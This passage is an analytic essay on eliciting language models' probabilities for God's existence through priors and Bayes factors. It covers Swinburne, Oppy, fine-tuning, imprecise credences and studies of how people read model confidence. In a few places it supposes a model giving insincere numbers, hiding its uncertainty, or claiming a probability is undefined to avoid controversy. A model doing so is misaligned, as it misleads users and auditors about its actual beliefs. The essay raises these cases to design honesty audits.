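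Without numbers, even a careful comparison may not show where two people disagree. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2025), in a post also called *The Probability of God*, says that both his prior and his posterior for God are probably lower than Adelstein's, but declines to give a number for either. Readers can't tell from this whether the two men disagree about the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one went from 10% to 53% and the other from 1% to 9%. Both would have used a Bayes factor of 10.

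### Swinburne's two grades of argument

Huemer was writing about a debate in which Adelstein and the atheist Matt Dillahunty got stuck on a question of probability. According to Philosophical Muser's *Playing Dice With God Probabilities* (2025), they argued at length about whether a man found beside two dice, both showing six, had rolled them or placed them that way.

Suppose that anyone who places two dice sets them both to six. A roll produces two sixes one time in 36, so two sixes favour placing over rolling by a factor of 36 and must make it more probable that the man placed the dice. But if people place dice only once for every 99 times they roll them, that probability rises from 1% to just 27%, and he still probably rolled them.

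Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse here. He calls an argument C-inductive if its evidence makes a hypothesis more probable than it was before, and P-inductive if its evidence makes the hypothesis more probable than not (Jäger 2017, *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*). The two sixes provide a good C-inductive argument that the man placed the dice, but not a good P-inductive one.

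Swinburne needs the distinction because he grants that theism starts with a fairly low probability. In *The Existence of God* he argues that five kinds of evidence each raise it: the existence of a physical universe, its order and beauty, the existence of conscious beings, their nature and needs, and reports of miracles. Golding's review, *The Existence of God, 2d ed*, notes that Swinburne doesn't think any single argument makes God more probable than not. Swinburne therefore needs a cumulative case, which critics can't defeat by showing that each argument is inconclusive alone, a technique he calls "divide and rule".

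To illustrate such a case with invented numbers, suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 1% and there are five conditionally independent pieces of evidence for it, each with a Bayes factor of 3. Any one piece alone raises the probability to 3%, four together raise it to 45%, and all five raise it to 71%. Swinburne himself puts the probability of theism at roughly one half on the five kinds of evidence, then argues that it rises above one half because so many people seem to have experienced God.

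The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that merely raising the probability that God exists is a very weak result. Secular Frontier's *Swinburne's Case for God* (2011) illustrates this with a lottery ticket, which makes its buyer more likely to win millions but still very unlikely to do so. Mackie's objection is a good reason to ask a model for both a prior and a set of Bayes factors, since "this is evidence for God" could describe evidence that leaves God's existence very improbable or evidence that makes it very likely.

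Swinburne says that exact values are impossible here and offers only rough, arbitrary ones. Jäger describes how another philosopher, Winfried Löffler, put numbers to Swinburne's verbal claims. In the first edition of the book, Swinburne allowed that the prior of theism may be low, but said that the probability that theism is false and the evidence occurs anyway is "very, very much lower". Löffler set both the prior and the probability of the evidence given theism at 0.01. If the other probability is 0.0001, the posterior is 50%. If it is 0.000001, the posterior is 99% before anyone has considered religious experience, which could then raise it only slightly.

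In the second edition, Swinburne suggests figures that avoid this result: a probability of 1/3 for the evidence given theism, and a posterior of about 1/2 before counting religious experience. But these two figures imply that the other quantity is a third of the prior, which is hardly "very, very much lower". Jäger complains that Swinburne gives little independent argument for the new values. Swinburne may have a good answer, but critics could press him on this point only after someone had assigned numbers to his claims.

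### What a stated prior would show about a model

Suppose two language models both reply that thoughtful people disagree about God, that the evidence is mixed and that they lean slightly towards naturalism. When an auditor asks for their numbers, both put the probability of theism at about 0.11. The first gives a prior of 0.5 and a combined Bayes factor of 1/8, so by its figures the evidence counts heavily against God. The second gives a prior of 0.01 and a combined factor of about 12, so the evidence counts in God's favour. Their original replies did not show this difference. A user who wants to challenge them should ask the first about suffering and the second why its prior is so low.

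An auditor could also check whether a model applies the same standard to every user. Its Bayes factor for suffering should not depend on whether the user claims to be a Christian or an atheist, because the suffering in the world is the same in both cases. A change in that factor from 0.1 to 0.5 is easier to detect and harder to deny than a change of emphasis between two carefully balanced paragraphs, provided the auditor repeats the question often enough to rule out chance.

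Stating priors makes a model's hedging easier to interpret. "I'm uncertain" might mean that strong considerations cancel out, that the model doesn't know how to weigh one of them, or that it would rather not answer. In an audit, considerations that cancel out would appear as large Bayes factors on both sides, and one the model can't weigh would appear as a gap on one line. A model that would rather not answer would have to decline a specific request. It may have good reasons to, but a user who reads "I'd rather not give a number" knows that the model is withholding one. An appeal to humility, like those on Opper's website, would have to show up in either the prior or the Bayes factors.

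Making a model state its priors mostly serves sincerity, one of the three senses of honesty. A vague enough paragraph is compatible with almost any internal state, so it can hardly misreport one. A prior of 0.01 is definite, so researchers can compare it with the model's token probabilities, its answers in other conversations and the bets it accepts. A model can still give an insincere number, but it runs a greater risk of contradicting itself. Stating a prior on the question of God does not improve calibration, because there is no outcome to score it against.

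An audit supplies numbers that can be tested for faithfulness, such as a stated factor of 5 for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a belief came from those numbers. The First Things writer calculated a probability of 99%, but reported being more confident than that and concluded that the formula is useful but "not exact". A model with a similar mismatch might not report it.

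## The case that stated numbers give false precision

Critics of credence audits object that the numbers look more exact than the judgements behind them. They say that the inputs are guesses, that the arithmetic makes the guesses look like measurements, and that anyone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that lead to it.

The complaint is older than language models. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it described likelihoods in words because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) quote this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They also quote a textbook in which Mark Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

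A model that gives fine-tuning a Bayes factor of 5 can't base that number on observed frequencies, because nobody can count universes with and without a God the way a mechanic can count cars to find out how often worn brake pads squeal. Some theists go further and say that humans know too little about God's reasons to judge how probable evil would be if God exists. Climenhaga argues in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* that if they are right, the probability of God given the evil in the world is also largely unknowable, because it depends on the probability they decline to estimate.

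Multiplication hides how rough the inputs were. Multiplying six guesses can give 67%, with no sign that the second digit is meaningless. A person's hand calculation was at least weak evidence of care, but a model can produce a calculation for any question in seconds. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about science in general, arguing that developers optimise generative AI to produce output that people find plausible, so a convincing appearance becomes a poor guide to truth. It cites a test in which reviewers mistook about a third of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones.

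### How far modest errors spread

In a calculation like Unwin's, a prior of 50% and six factors give posterior odds of 2, or 67%. Suppose each factor is uncertain by about a factor of two, so that someone who writes 2 thinks there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the right value is between 1 and 4. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes the combined error easy to calculate.

The logarithm of the posterior odds is ln 2, or 0.69. An error of a factor of two is also 0.69 on this scale, and it serves as one standard deviation for each factor. If the six errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is

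$$\sqrt{6} \times 0.69 \approx 1.70$$

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way:

$$0.69 \pm 1.96 \times 1.70 \approx 0.69 \pm 3.33$$

That is from −2.63 to 4.02. Converting back from logarithms gives odds between about 0.072 and 56, or probabilities between about 7% and 98%.

A factor of two is a modest error, since neighbouring values on Unwin's scale differ by at least that much. Even if the standard deviation were only a factor of 1.2, the range would run from 45% to 83%, so the calculation could not establish that God is more likely than not to exist. Both ranges also depend on the 50% prior being exactly right.

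A supporter of audits can reply that people often have to act on one number, and the posterior is defensible as a best guess. Averaging it over all the possible errors in the factor-of-two case gives about 61%, which isn't far from 67%. But the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with two red balls and one blue is also 67%, and nobody could reasonably revise that to 7%. An audit that reports only the posterior makes the two cases look alike, which is one reason some people prefer a range.

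Independent errors partly cancel, but someone who wants a particular answer can push every factor in the same direction. Doubling all six factors multiplies their product by 64 and gives a probability of 99%, while halving them gives 3%. Each change would be easy to defend. A user could also ask a model for a calculation that ends at 90%, and other readers could not tell from the arithmetic that the conclusion was chosen first.

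### Oppy's comparison without numbers

Graham Oppy, a philosopher at Monash University who defends naturalism, would compare worldviews without assigning them probabilities. In *Conflict*, an essay for the Evangelical Philosophical Society, Oppy writes that a neutral assessment of worldviews "cannot be Bayesian" because the role of priors, among other things, creates crippling problems. Oppy instead compares theism and naturalism as whole theories. *The Best Argument against God* (2013) gives four standards for the comparison: simplicity, fit with the data, how much a theory explains, and how well it predicts and guides future inquiry. A theory clearly wins if it makes fewer commitments than its rival and explains no less at any point.

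Oppy's *Arguments for Atheism* applies this approach to nine kinds of evidence, including fine-tuning, consciousness and reports of miracles. On fine-tuning, Oppy argues that theists and naturalists have the same answers available. Whether a theist says that the first state of things had to be one that would lead to life or that it just happened to be one, a naturalist can say the same of the first natural state. Theism therefore explains fine-tuning no better than naturalism, and naturalism is simpler because it does without a supernatural cause. Oppy reaches similar conclusions about the other eight.

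On this view, an audit would produce a table of comparisons instead of a calculation. Oppy's *My Two Cents Worth* describes a suitable procedure. The model would first set out theism and naturalism in the same detail, including what each accepts without explanation. It would then check both for contradictions with equal care. Finally, it would say for each kind of evidence whether one theory explains it better, and why. If one theory did at least as well on every standard and better on some, the model would prefer it. Otherwise it might have to report no clear winner. A user could object that the model had left out one of naturalism's unexplained assumptions, or had described theism in its crudest form.

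Such an audit avoids invented decimals, but it often won't reach a verdict. Oppy concedes that the four standards give no guidance when one theory fits the data better but leaves more unexplained. In *Arguments for Atheism*, Oppy also doubts that anyone could complete the comparison, even in principle.

More seriously, a verdict of "no advantage" can hide a judgement about probability. In the earlier dice example, rolling and placing could both account for two sixes, but placing made them 36 times as likely. Two theories can likewise offer the same kinds of answer to fine-tuning without making it equally likely. A naturalist can avoid this difference by saying that the universe had to permit life, but then someone has to judge the prior probability of that version of naturalism.

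Small advantages can also add up, as they do in Swinburne's cumulative case. A reviewer of Oppy's earlier book *Arguing about Gods* points out that someone might give each of a dozen doctrines only a 10% chance and still think it fairly likely that at least one is true. (If the doctrines are independent, the chance is 72%.) Oppy answers such worries by judging all the evidence together, as the whole-theory comparison tries to do. But suppose theism had a slight edge, a Bayes factor of 1.5, on each of nine independent kinds of evidence. An assessor who called each one a tie would leave out most of the case for theism, because the nine factors together come to about 38, enough to raise a prior of 10% to 81%.

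### Whether words are safer

Words can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Its author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

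*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested whether language models and people mean the same thing by expressions of probability. It asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they put "possible" at about 51%, against 37% for people, and most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to imagine a lower probability than the model would assign to the word.

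Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 percentage points of the original on average. Llama 3 8B's was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The better models therefore use these words fairly consistently, at least when the words stand alone. But small errors matter near zero, because the odds at 5% are about five times those at 1%. A prior for theism may well be that low, and ordinary English has few agreed words for such differences.

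The claim can also affect how a model interprets a word like "probably". According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. If the effect extends to religion, a model that leans towards naturalism might read "probably" as a lower probability in "God probably exists" than in "God probably does not exist".

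Hedges can also fade as text moves between models. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed a cautious scientific text from model to model many times. The wording became more assertive, and readers found it more credible, although the evidence had not changed. A credence of 0.11 has an advantage here because a later reader can at least check whether a model copied it correctly.

Other evidence favours words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. That scale is cruder than a probability, so the figure may not carry over to audits. But the result suggests that asking for a number can introduce an error that the model would have avoided in prose. Numbers may be easier to pass on accurately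 but still describe the model's uncertainty less well than words do.

### What rounding costs a forecaster

Lowenthal's question about 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 can be answered where outcomes are available. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and measured how much worse its Brier score became. Seven categories correspond roughly to a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to "we judge that it will" or "won't". If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, rounding should not have made the scores worse. If the forecasters had been badly overconfident, rounding might even have improved the scores by pulling extreme forecasts towards the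 middle.

The table gives the median increase in error across questions. The superforecasters are people who had ranked in the top 2% in a year of the tournament.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding forecasts to two or three categories made every group less accurate, so even guesses based on judgement can contain information that vague words lose. The percentage increase in the superforecasters' error looks large partly because their errors were so small. For untrained individuals, seven categories were almost as accurate as exact percentages.

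These results answer only part of the objection. All the forecasters gave numbers, and Friedman and colleagues rounded them afterwards, so the study doesn't show that asking for numbers improves anyone's judgement. More importantly, every question had an outcome that someone could check, on average 76 days after a forecast. The value of a fine distinction depended on the forecaster's skill, which the researchers could measure from those outcomes. No outcome will show whether a model that gives theism 0.11 rather than 0.14 resembles a superforecaster or has no skill at the question. If it has no skill, rounding its number would lose nothing.

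### How readers take the numbers

The objection also depends on the assumption that numbers impress people. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. Each group saw the answer with a percentage (85% or 30%), a label for high or low confidence, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing added.

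People initially trusted the chatbot least when it gave percentages, and significantly less than when it used plain confidence labels, though the differences between formats were small. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that any number makes an answer seem authoritative.

Participants did respond to the level of confidence. Across all the formats that expressed it, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Being correct raised an answer's rating by almost exactly the same amount, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that high confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers less than those of correct ones.

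In interviews with eight users, most said they preferred percentages to labels and thought them more "exact", but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. A reader of an audit could make a similar mistake and take a posterior of 0.11 as the result of an established procedure for measuring the probability that God exists.

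An audit also gives reasons for its number, and these may matter more than the number. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. In others, citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. A prior followed by six Bayes factors is this kind of explanation, and it is much longer than the bare percentages that Warren and colleagues tested.

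Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been correct, trust depended overwhelmingly on that, and how the chatbot had marked its confidence no longer made a detectable difference. People who read a model's credence in God will never get that feedback, so even a small initial effect on their trust could last.

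## The case that these questions have no determinate probability

Some philosophers and scientists object that theism has no correct probability, so a credence of 0.11 can't be even roughly right. This objection goes deeper than the complaint that 0.11 is too precise, since an overly precise number could still be roughly right.

### Unknown and undefined probabilities

Suppose a bag holds 100 red and blue balls, and a stranger isn't told how many are red. The stranger doesn't know the probability of drawing a red ball, but that probability exists, and anyone could find it by counting the balls. Now suppose someone asks for the probability that a whole number picked at random, with every whole number equally likely, is below 1,000. That probability is undefined because no such pick is possible, for a reason explained below.

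An honest model should treat the two cases differently. It can say that it doesn't know how many balls are red and still offer 0.5 as its own credence, because nothing it has learned favours either colour. It should explain why the lottery question has no answer, since even replying "somewhere between 0 and 1" would suggest that there is one.

Climenhaga applies this distinction to the probability that God, if real, would permit the evil in the world. Sceptical theists, who hold that humans know too little about God's reasons to judge such things, often say that nobody can know this probability. They mean that people can't even say that a low value is more likely than a high one, so they would also reject the kind of guess that gives 0.5 for the bag. The philosopher Mark Murphy argues instead that God's choice has no probability in advance, because God has reasons that would justify preventing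 suffering but none that require it.

An undefined probability can make others undefined. Climenhaga's argument about unknowable probabilities applies here too. If the probability of evil given theism is undefined, so is the probability of theism given evil. The same reasoning gives us a reason to doubt the view, held by some philosophers, that free human choices have no probability in advance. On that view, there was no probability that Shakespeare would write *Hamlet*, so there is no probability that he existed given evidence that includes the play, yet that probability seems high.

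However, an audit needs only the ratio of two probabilities, and people can sometimes judge a ratio without knowing either number. They can see that one tree is twice as tall as another without knowing the height of either. Similarly, a man may have no idea how likely he was to tie his left shoe first this morning, but he can see that God's existence makes no difference to that probability, so the Bayes factor is 1.

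### A word with several meanings

The simplest argument against giving "God exists" a probability is that the sentence can express different claims. *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (Donahue 2024) separates two that writers on fine-tuning defend. One is that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good person designed the universe. The other, "minimal theism", is only that some mind beyond the universe designed it. The same evidence can bear on such claims differently. *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence* (Anderson and Russell 2021) discusses the objection that people's sense of God's absence may count against theism in general but not against more specific conceptions of God.

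The obvious reply to ambiguity is to fix a definition first, as all six models on one of Opper's pages asked to do. A model can also give a separate number for each meaning, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on another page. Ambiguity is therefore a reason to split a question rather than refuse it. People will still dispute words such as "perfect", but they can forecast recessions even though economists disagree about borderline cases.

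### Infinite ranges of physical constants

Even with a precise definition of God, some of the evidence may have no probability. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) raised this problem for fine-tuning in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*. Suppose that a physical constant could take any value from 0 to R, all equally likely, and that life is possible only within a range of width Δ. The probability of a life-permitting value is then Δ/R, or one in a million if Δ is 1 and R is a million. But if the constant could be any positive number, R is infinite.

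To see why this matters, divide the positive numbers into stretches of length 1: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on without end. If all values are equally likely, every stretch has the same probability p. Together the stretches cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But

$$p + p + p + \dots = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ \infty & \text{if } p > 0 \end{cases}$$

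No value of p makes the probabilities add up to 1, so there is no uniform probability over an infinite range. A fair lottery over all whole numbers is impossible for the same reason.

Someone might answer that p is zero and therefore small. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, object that every finite range would then have probability zero, however wide. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, gives the example of a constant that had to lie between 1.000 and 1.001, which would be no more remarkable than one that could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 10,000,000. Pruss accepts this and defends the argument from "coarse-tuning" too. He also questions the assumption that infinitely many probabilities must add up in the usual way.

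Barnes (2017) replies in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* that physics supplies the missing limits. A constant belongs to a theory, so it can only take values for which the theory makes sense. Present theories break down for a particle with the Planck mass, about 0.02 milligrams, because their equations imply that it would be a black hole. This limits quantities such as the strength of the Higgs field, which gives other particles their masses, and the energy of empty space.

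Other constants have no units. Some of these are angles, which have a limited range. Others may have no upper limit, but physicists expect them to be fairly close to 1, so they don't treat all values as equally likely. Unequal probabilities can cover an infinite range and still add up to 1, for example 1/2 for values from 0 to 1, 1/4 for values from 1 to 2, 1/8 for values from 2 to 3, and so on.

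Barnes adds that the objection would undermine much more than fine-tuning. To test a theory with an adjustable constant, physicists must average its predictions over the constant's possible values. If those values have no probabilities, the theory predicts nothing.

Some critics also object that no physical process ever picked the constants, so they had no chances. *It's all in your head* (2026) answers that fine-tuning arguments don't need physical chances, because their probabilities can express a reasoner's uncertainty. Barnes illustrates the difference with an urn that holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The probability of drawing yellow is 0.01 if the person drawing ignores colour, but nobody has said so. Suppose the urn is transparent, and an observer gives a 50% credence to a person who ignores colour, 25% to one who wants yellow and 25% to one who wants purple. The observer's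 credence in yellow is then

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 0.26$$

although nobody has specified any physical chances.

In *A Reasonable Little Question*, Barnes (2020) uses the limits from physics to estimate how probable life-permitting constants are under naturalism. The estimates are at most 10⁻⁹⁰ for the energy of empty space, 10⁻³³ for the Higgs field, and 10⁻¹³ for the electron and the two lightest quarks together. Their product is at most 10⁻¹³⁶.

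This reply shows that the probability can be defined, but not that 10⁻¹³⁶ is the right value. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) says that Barnes was apparently the first to justify a uniform distribution over a finite range, but that a full assessment would require the constants' fundamental probability distributions. The estimate also takes the current laws of physics as given. If a naturalist thinks there is a 1% chance that some deeper law makes life-permitting constants likely, the probability of such constants under naturalism is roughly 0.01, and fine-tuning can favour theism by a factor of at most about 100.

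Barnes answers that deeper laws might just as well need more fine-tuning as less, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they don't cancel in an average, because a 1% chance of laws that make life likely outweighs any number of possibilities with probabilities near zero. Barnes also points out that physicists have never found laws that permit life without fine-tuning. That is a reason to give such laws a probability below 1%, but hardly one as low as 10⁻¹³⁶. A model's Bayes factor for fine-tuning may therefore depend mostly on its credence in undiscovered physics.

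### What a God would be likely to do

Fine-tuning favours theism only if a life-permitting universe is more likely under theism than under naturalism. Critics such as Oppy, Elliott Sober and Neil Manson doubt that anyone can tell whether it is. A cosmic mind might prefer a universe with a single iron atom, or an empty one. Donahue calls this the divine psychology objection.

A tiny probability under naturalism doesn't answer this objection, as Donahue shows with a poker example from the philosopher Michael Rota. Any three particular hands are as improbable as three particular royal flushes, but only the royal flushes suggest that the dealer cheated, because people know which hands a cheat would want.

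John Hawthorne, Yoav Isaacs and Barnes defend the fine-tuning argument by appealing to cases of spectacular evidence, such as the stars rearranging themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed. They argue that if people knew nothing about God's aims, even this would be no evidence for God, which is absurd. Donahue agrees that the example shows people aren't totally ignorant of God's aims, but points out that it doesn't show God would be likely to want living things.

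Another philosopher, Jason Waller, defines theism as the hypothesis that there is a god-like being who wanted intelligent life. On that definition, a life-permitting universe is almost certain if theism is true. Donahue objects that this only moves the problem to the prior. As with Carrier's rule for added hypotheses, the prior must be multiplied by the probability that God would want life, and critics say nobody knows that probability.

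Barnes tries counting God's possible reasons for creating a universe. If there are n equally plausible reasons and one of them is to make living things, the probability of a life-permitting universe is at least 1/n. Even if n is 10⁹⁰, 1/n is far more than 10⁻¹³⁶. But Donahue thinks there are infinitely many possible reasons, such as wanting exactly three electrons, so Barnes must show that life is a likelier aim than most.

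Rota answers, and Donahue accepts, that beings like humans are objectively valuable and three iron atoms are not. People who doubt that anything is objectively valuable can still give the idea some credence. Suppose the chance that objective value exists is one in a billion, and the chance that a designer would then make a life-permitting universe is also one in a billion. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which is still far larger than 10⁻¹³⁶.

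This reply gives only a lower limit for the probability. The limit is useful only because the probability under naturalism is so small. If that probability is closer to 0.01, a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't show which side fine-tuning favours, and defenders need a much more definite view of what God would want.

Sceptical theists use similar doubts about God's aims to defend theism. *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains their reasoning with a chess analogy. A novice who can't see a good reason for a grandmaster's move can't conclude that there isn't one. Likewise, people who can't see why God would permit some evil can't conclude that God has no reason.

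But this defence also blocks arguments for God. *Is It a Crock to Use Bayes' Theorem to Measure Evidence*, a blog post about Bayesian arguments for and against God, calls it "a double-edged sword". If people know too little about God to say how probable suffering is under theism, they also know too little to say that fine-tuning is more probable under theism than under naturalism.

Climenhaga calculates how sceptical theism affects the probability of theism. Suppose theism has a probability of 0.9 before considering evil, and the world's evil has a probability of 0.1 if God doesn't exist. If the probability of that evil given that God exists is 0.001, the probability of theism falls to about 8%. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of theism could be anything from 0 to about 98.9%. Further evidence can't raise the lower bound, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

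*The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (2025) considers a slightly narrower range that excludes 0 and 1. Further evidence could then raise the lower end, but with Climenhaga's other numbers and a minimum of one in a million, the probability of theism could still be as low as 1 in 11,000. According to the paper, the most promising fallback is to admit that people can judge the probability of the world's evil as a whole, and to remain sceptical only about arguments from individual evils.

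### Ranges and Elga's bets

Even if every probability in an audit is defined, the evidence may be too thin to support a single number. Some philosophers therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges or sets of probabilities. Suppose a woman can win £10 by betting correctly either that a fair coin will land heads or that a stranger's dog is over five years old, and she has no preference between the bets. If her credence about the dog were exactly 0.5, she would choose the dog bet once its prize rose to £11. If she still has no preference, a range such as 0.3 to 0.6 may describe her credence better.

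Bayes' rule applies to each probability in the range, so a Bayes factor of 3 turns a range of 0.1 to 0.5 into one of 0.25 to 0.75. Donahue favours imprecise credences and says that someone with no evidence should have the full range between 0 and 1. But the odds then run from zero to infinity, and multiplying them by any Bayes factor gives the same range. A model that began an audit with that range would therefore end with it, whatever the evidence.

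In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues against imprecise credences. He imagines someone who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose 10 dollars | win 15 dollars |
| Bet B | win 15 dollars | lose 10 dollars |
| Both bets | win 5 dollars | win 5 dollars |

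For someone with a credence of c, Bet A is worth 15 − 25c dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25c − 10. Bet A is worth taking if c is below 0.6, and Bet B if c is above 0.4, so anyone with a single credence should take at least one of them. Someone whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 might refuse Bet A because it loses money on average at 0.8, then refuse Bet B because it loses money on average at 0.1. That person would have turned down the certain 5 dollars that the two bets pay together. Elga concludes that rational credences must be single numbers.

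One reply is that people can compare whole plans. Taking both bets is better than taking neither at every probability in the range, so someone who plans ahead will not refuse both. Elga objects that, on this view, anyone who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B, while someone with the same beliefs who was offered only Bet B could refuse it. But an earlier choice can reasonably affect a later one when both belong to the same plan. In *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend imprecise credences by arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

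Even if Elga is right, his example shows only that people need to act as if they had a single number, not that their evidence determines one. An audit is supposed to report what the evidence supports.

### Having no credence at all

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects even a range of probabilities. In *Long-awaited God post*, he says that beliefs are for things that might eventually have an observable consequence for someone. He does have a belief about a God who answers prayers. He expects no help from that God in future, since that God did nothing during the Holocaust. But he says he has no belief about whether there is some intention behind the laws of physics, and not even the kind of uncertainty he has about next week's stock market. He has only "a long list of arguments and counterarguments".

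Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as personal degrees of confidence, would say that Aaronson has a credence anyway. Frank Ramsey, who helped found this approach in the 1920s, argued that people are always betting, in the sense that someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. De Finetti defined a person's credence as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. On this view, Aaronson reveals a credence in God through his choices, even if he is unaware of it.

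In the comments on the post, an anonymous reader argued that because God might exist, people should act in a way that allows for the possibility. Aaronson asked which church he should then go to, and how anyone could know that he wasn't already acting that way. His questions show the weakness of the betting argument, because staying at home on Sunday is consistent with either a low credence in God or a high credence in a God who doesn't require churchgoing.

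De Finetti's ticket would distinguish these cases if the bet could be settled, but nobody can settle a bet on whether God exists. Someone who names a price for the ticket therefore risks no money, and the price is little evidence of their credence. They might also be willing to buy the ticket for at most 0.05 and sell it for at least 0.40, which suggests a range rather than a single credence.

### When a number would be insincere

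A language model pressed for a probability of theism can nearly always produce one, even if its internal state doesn't support the number. If that state supports only a range from 0.05 to 0.40, an answer of 0.11 hides most of the uncertainty. If it supports no number, 0.11 is a false report. In that case the audit has made the model less sincere than if it had answered, like Aaronson, that it has arguments but no credence.

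An auditor could partly test whether a model has a determinate credence by asking it, in separate conversations, for its buying and selling prices for the same ticket, such as one that pays out if God exists. If the prices were far apart, or changed with small changes of wording, the model would probably have no single credence to report.

If models are allowed to decline, one that is only avoiding controversy can claim that the probability is undefined. An auditor should therefore ask which step has no number, and why. In the invented audit, the prior for theism is 0.2, fine-tuning multiplies the odds by 5, and suffering divides them by 10. If the model's reason for declining is that nobody can know the factor for suffering, it can still report a credence of 0.56 based on the prior and fine-tuning alone, but it can't give a final probability. If its reason is that nobody knows anything about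 what God would do, it also has to withdraw the factor for fine-tuning, which leaves only the prior of 0.2.

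## The case for ratios, ranges and repeated questions

Someone who accepts that a credence of 0.11 is too precise, and even that theism has no determinate prior, may still want to know how a model weighs the evidence. A compromise is to keep the audit but drop the single final number. The model estimates how strongly each piece of evidence favours theism or naturalism, gives a range instead of a point, and answers the same questions several times, and users supply their own priors.

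### The law of likelihood

Reporting only ratios is the policy of a school of statistics called likelihoodism. Its central rule, the law of likelihood, says that evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ exactly when

$$P(E\mid H_1) > P(E\mid H_2)$$

Likelihoodists measure the strength of the evidence by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is the Bayes factor.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, explains the rule with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns, one with 2% white balls and the other with 0.0001%. Drawing a white ball would be surprising with either urn, but it is 20,000 times more probable with the 2% urn, so it is evidence for that urn. An improbable result is therefore not automatically evidence against a hypothesis. Sober complains that advocates of intelligent design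 call complex organs improbable under evolution without saying how probable they would be under design. A language model's answer has the same gap if it covers only how improbable life-permitting constants are under naturalism.

Royall separates three questions: what the evidence supports, what to believe, and what to do. The law of likelihood addresses only the first. A doctor can also address the second, because records show how common a disease is, but no such records exist for deep theories. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, quotes Sober's remark that priors for such theories would have an objective basis if God had chosen the true ones by drawing balls from an urn whose contents people knew. Since nobody thinks that happened, Sober advises us to "change the subject" from belief to evidence.

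Ratios are also easier to combine than posteriors. In the blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk imagine two people, Jane and James, who each have a 20% credence that a coin is biased towards heads. Each tosses it five times. Jane's results favour bias by a factor of 7.5 and James's by 2.5, so Jane ends at 65% and James at 39%. Because the tosses are independent, the factors multiply to about 19, which raises the original 20% to 83%. Averaging the two posteriors gives 52%, which is too low because both already include the same sceptical prior. Similarly, a model's posterior for theism includes the model's own prior. If the model reports a Bayes factor instead, readers can apply it to their own prior.

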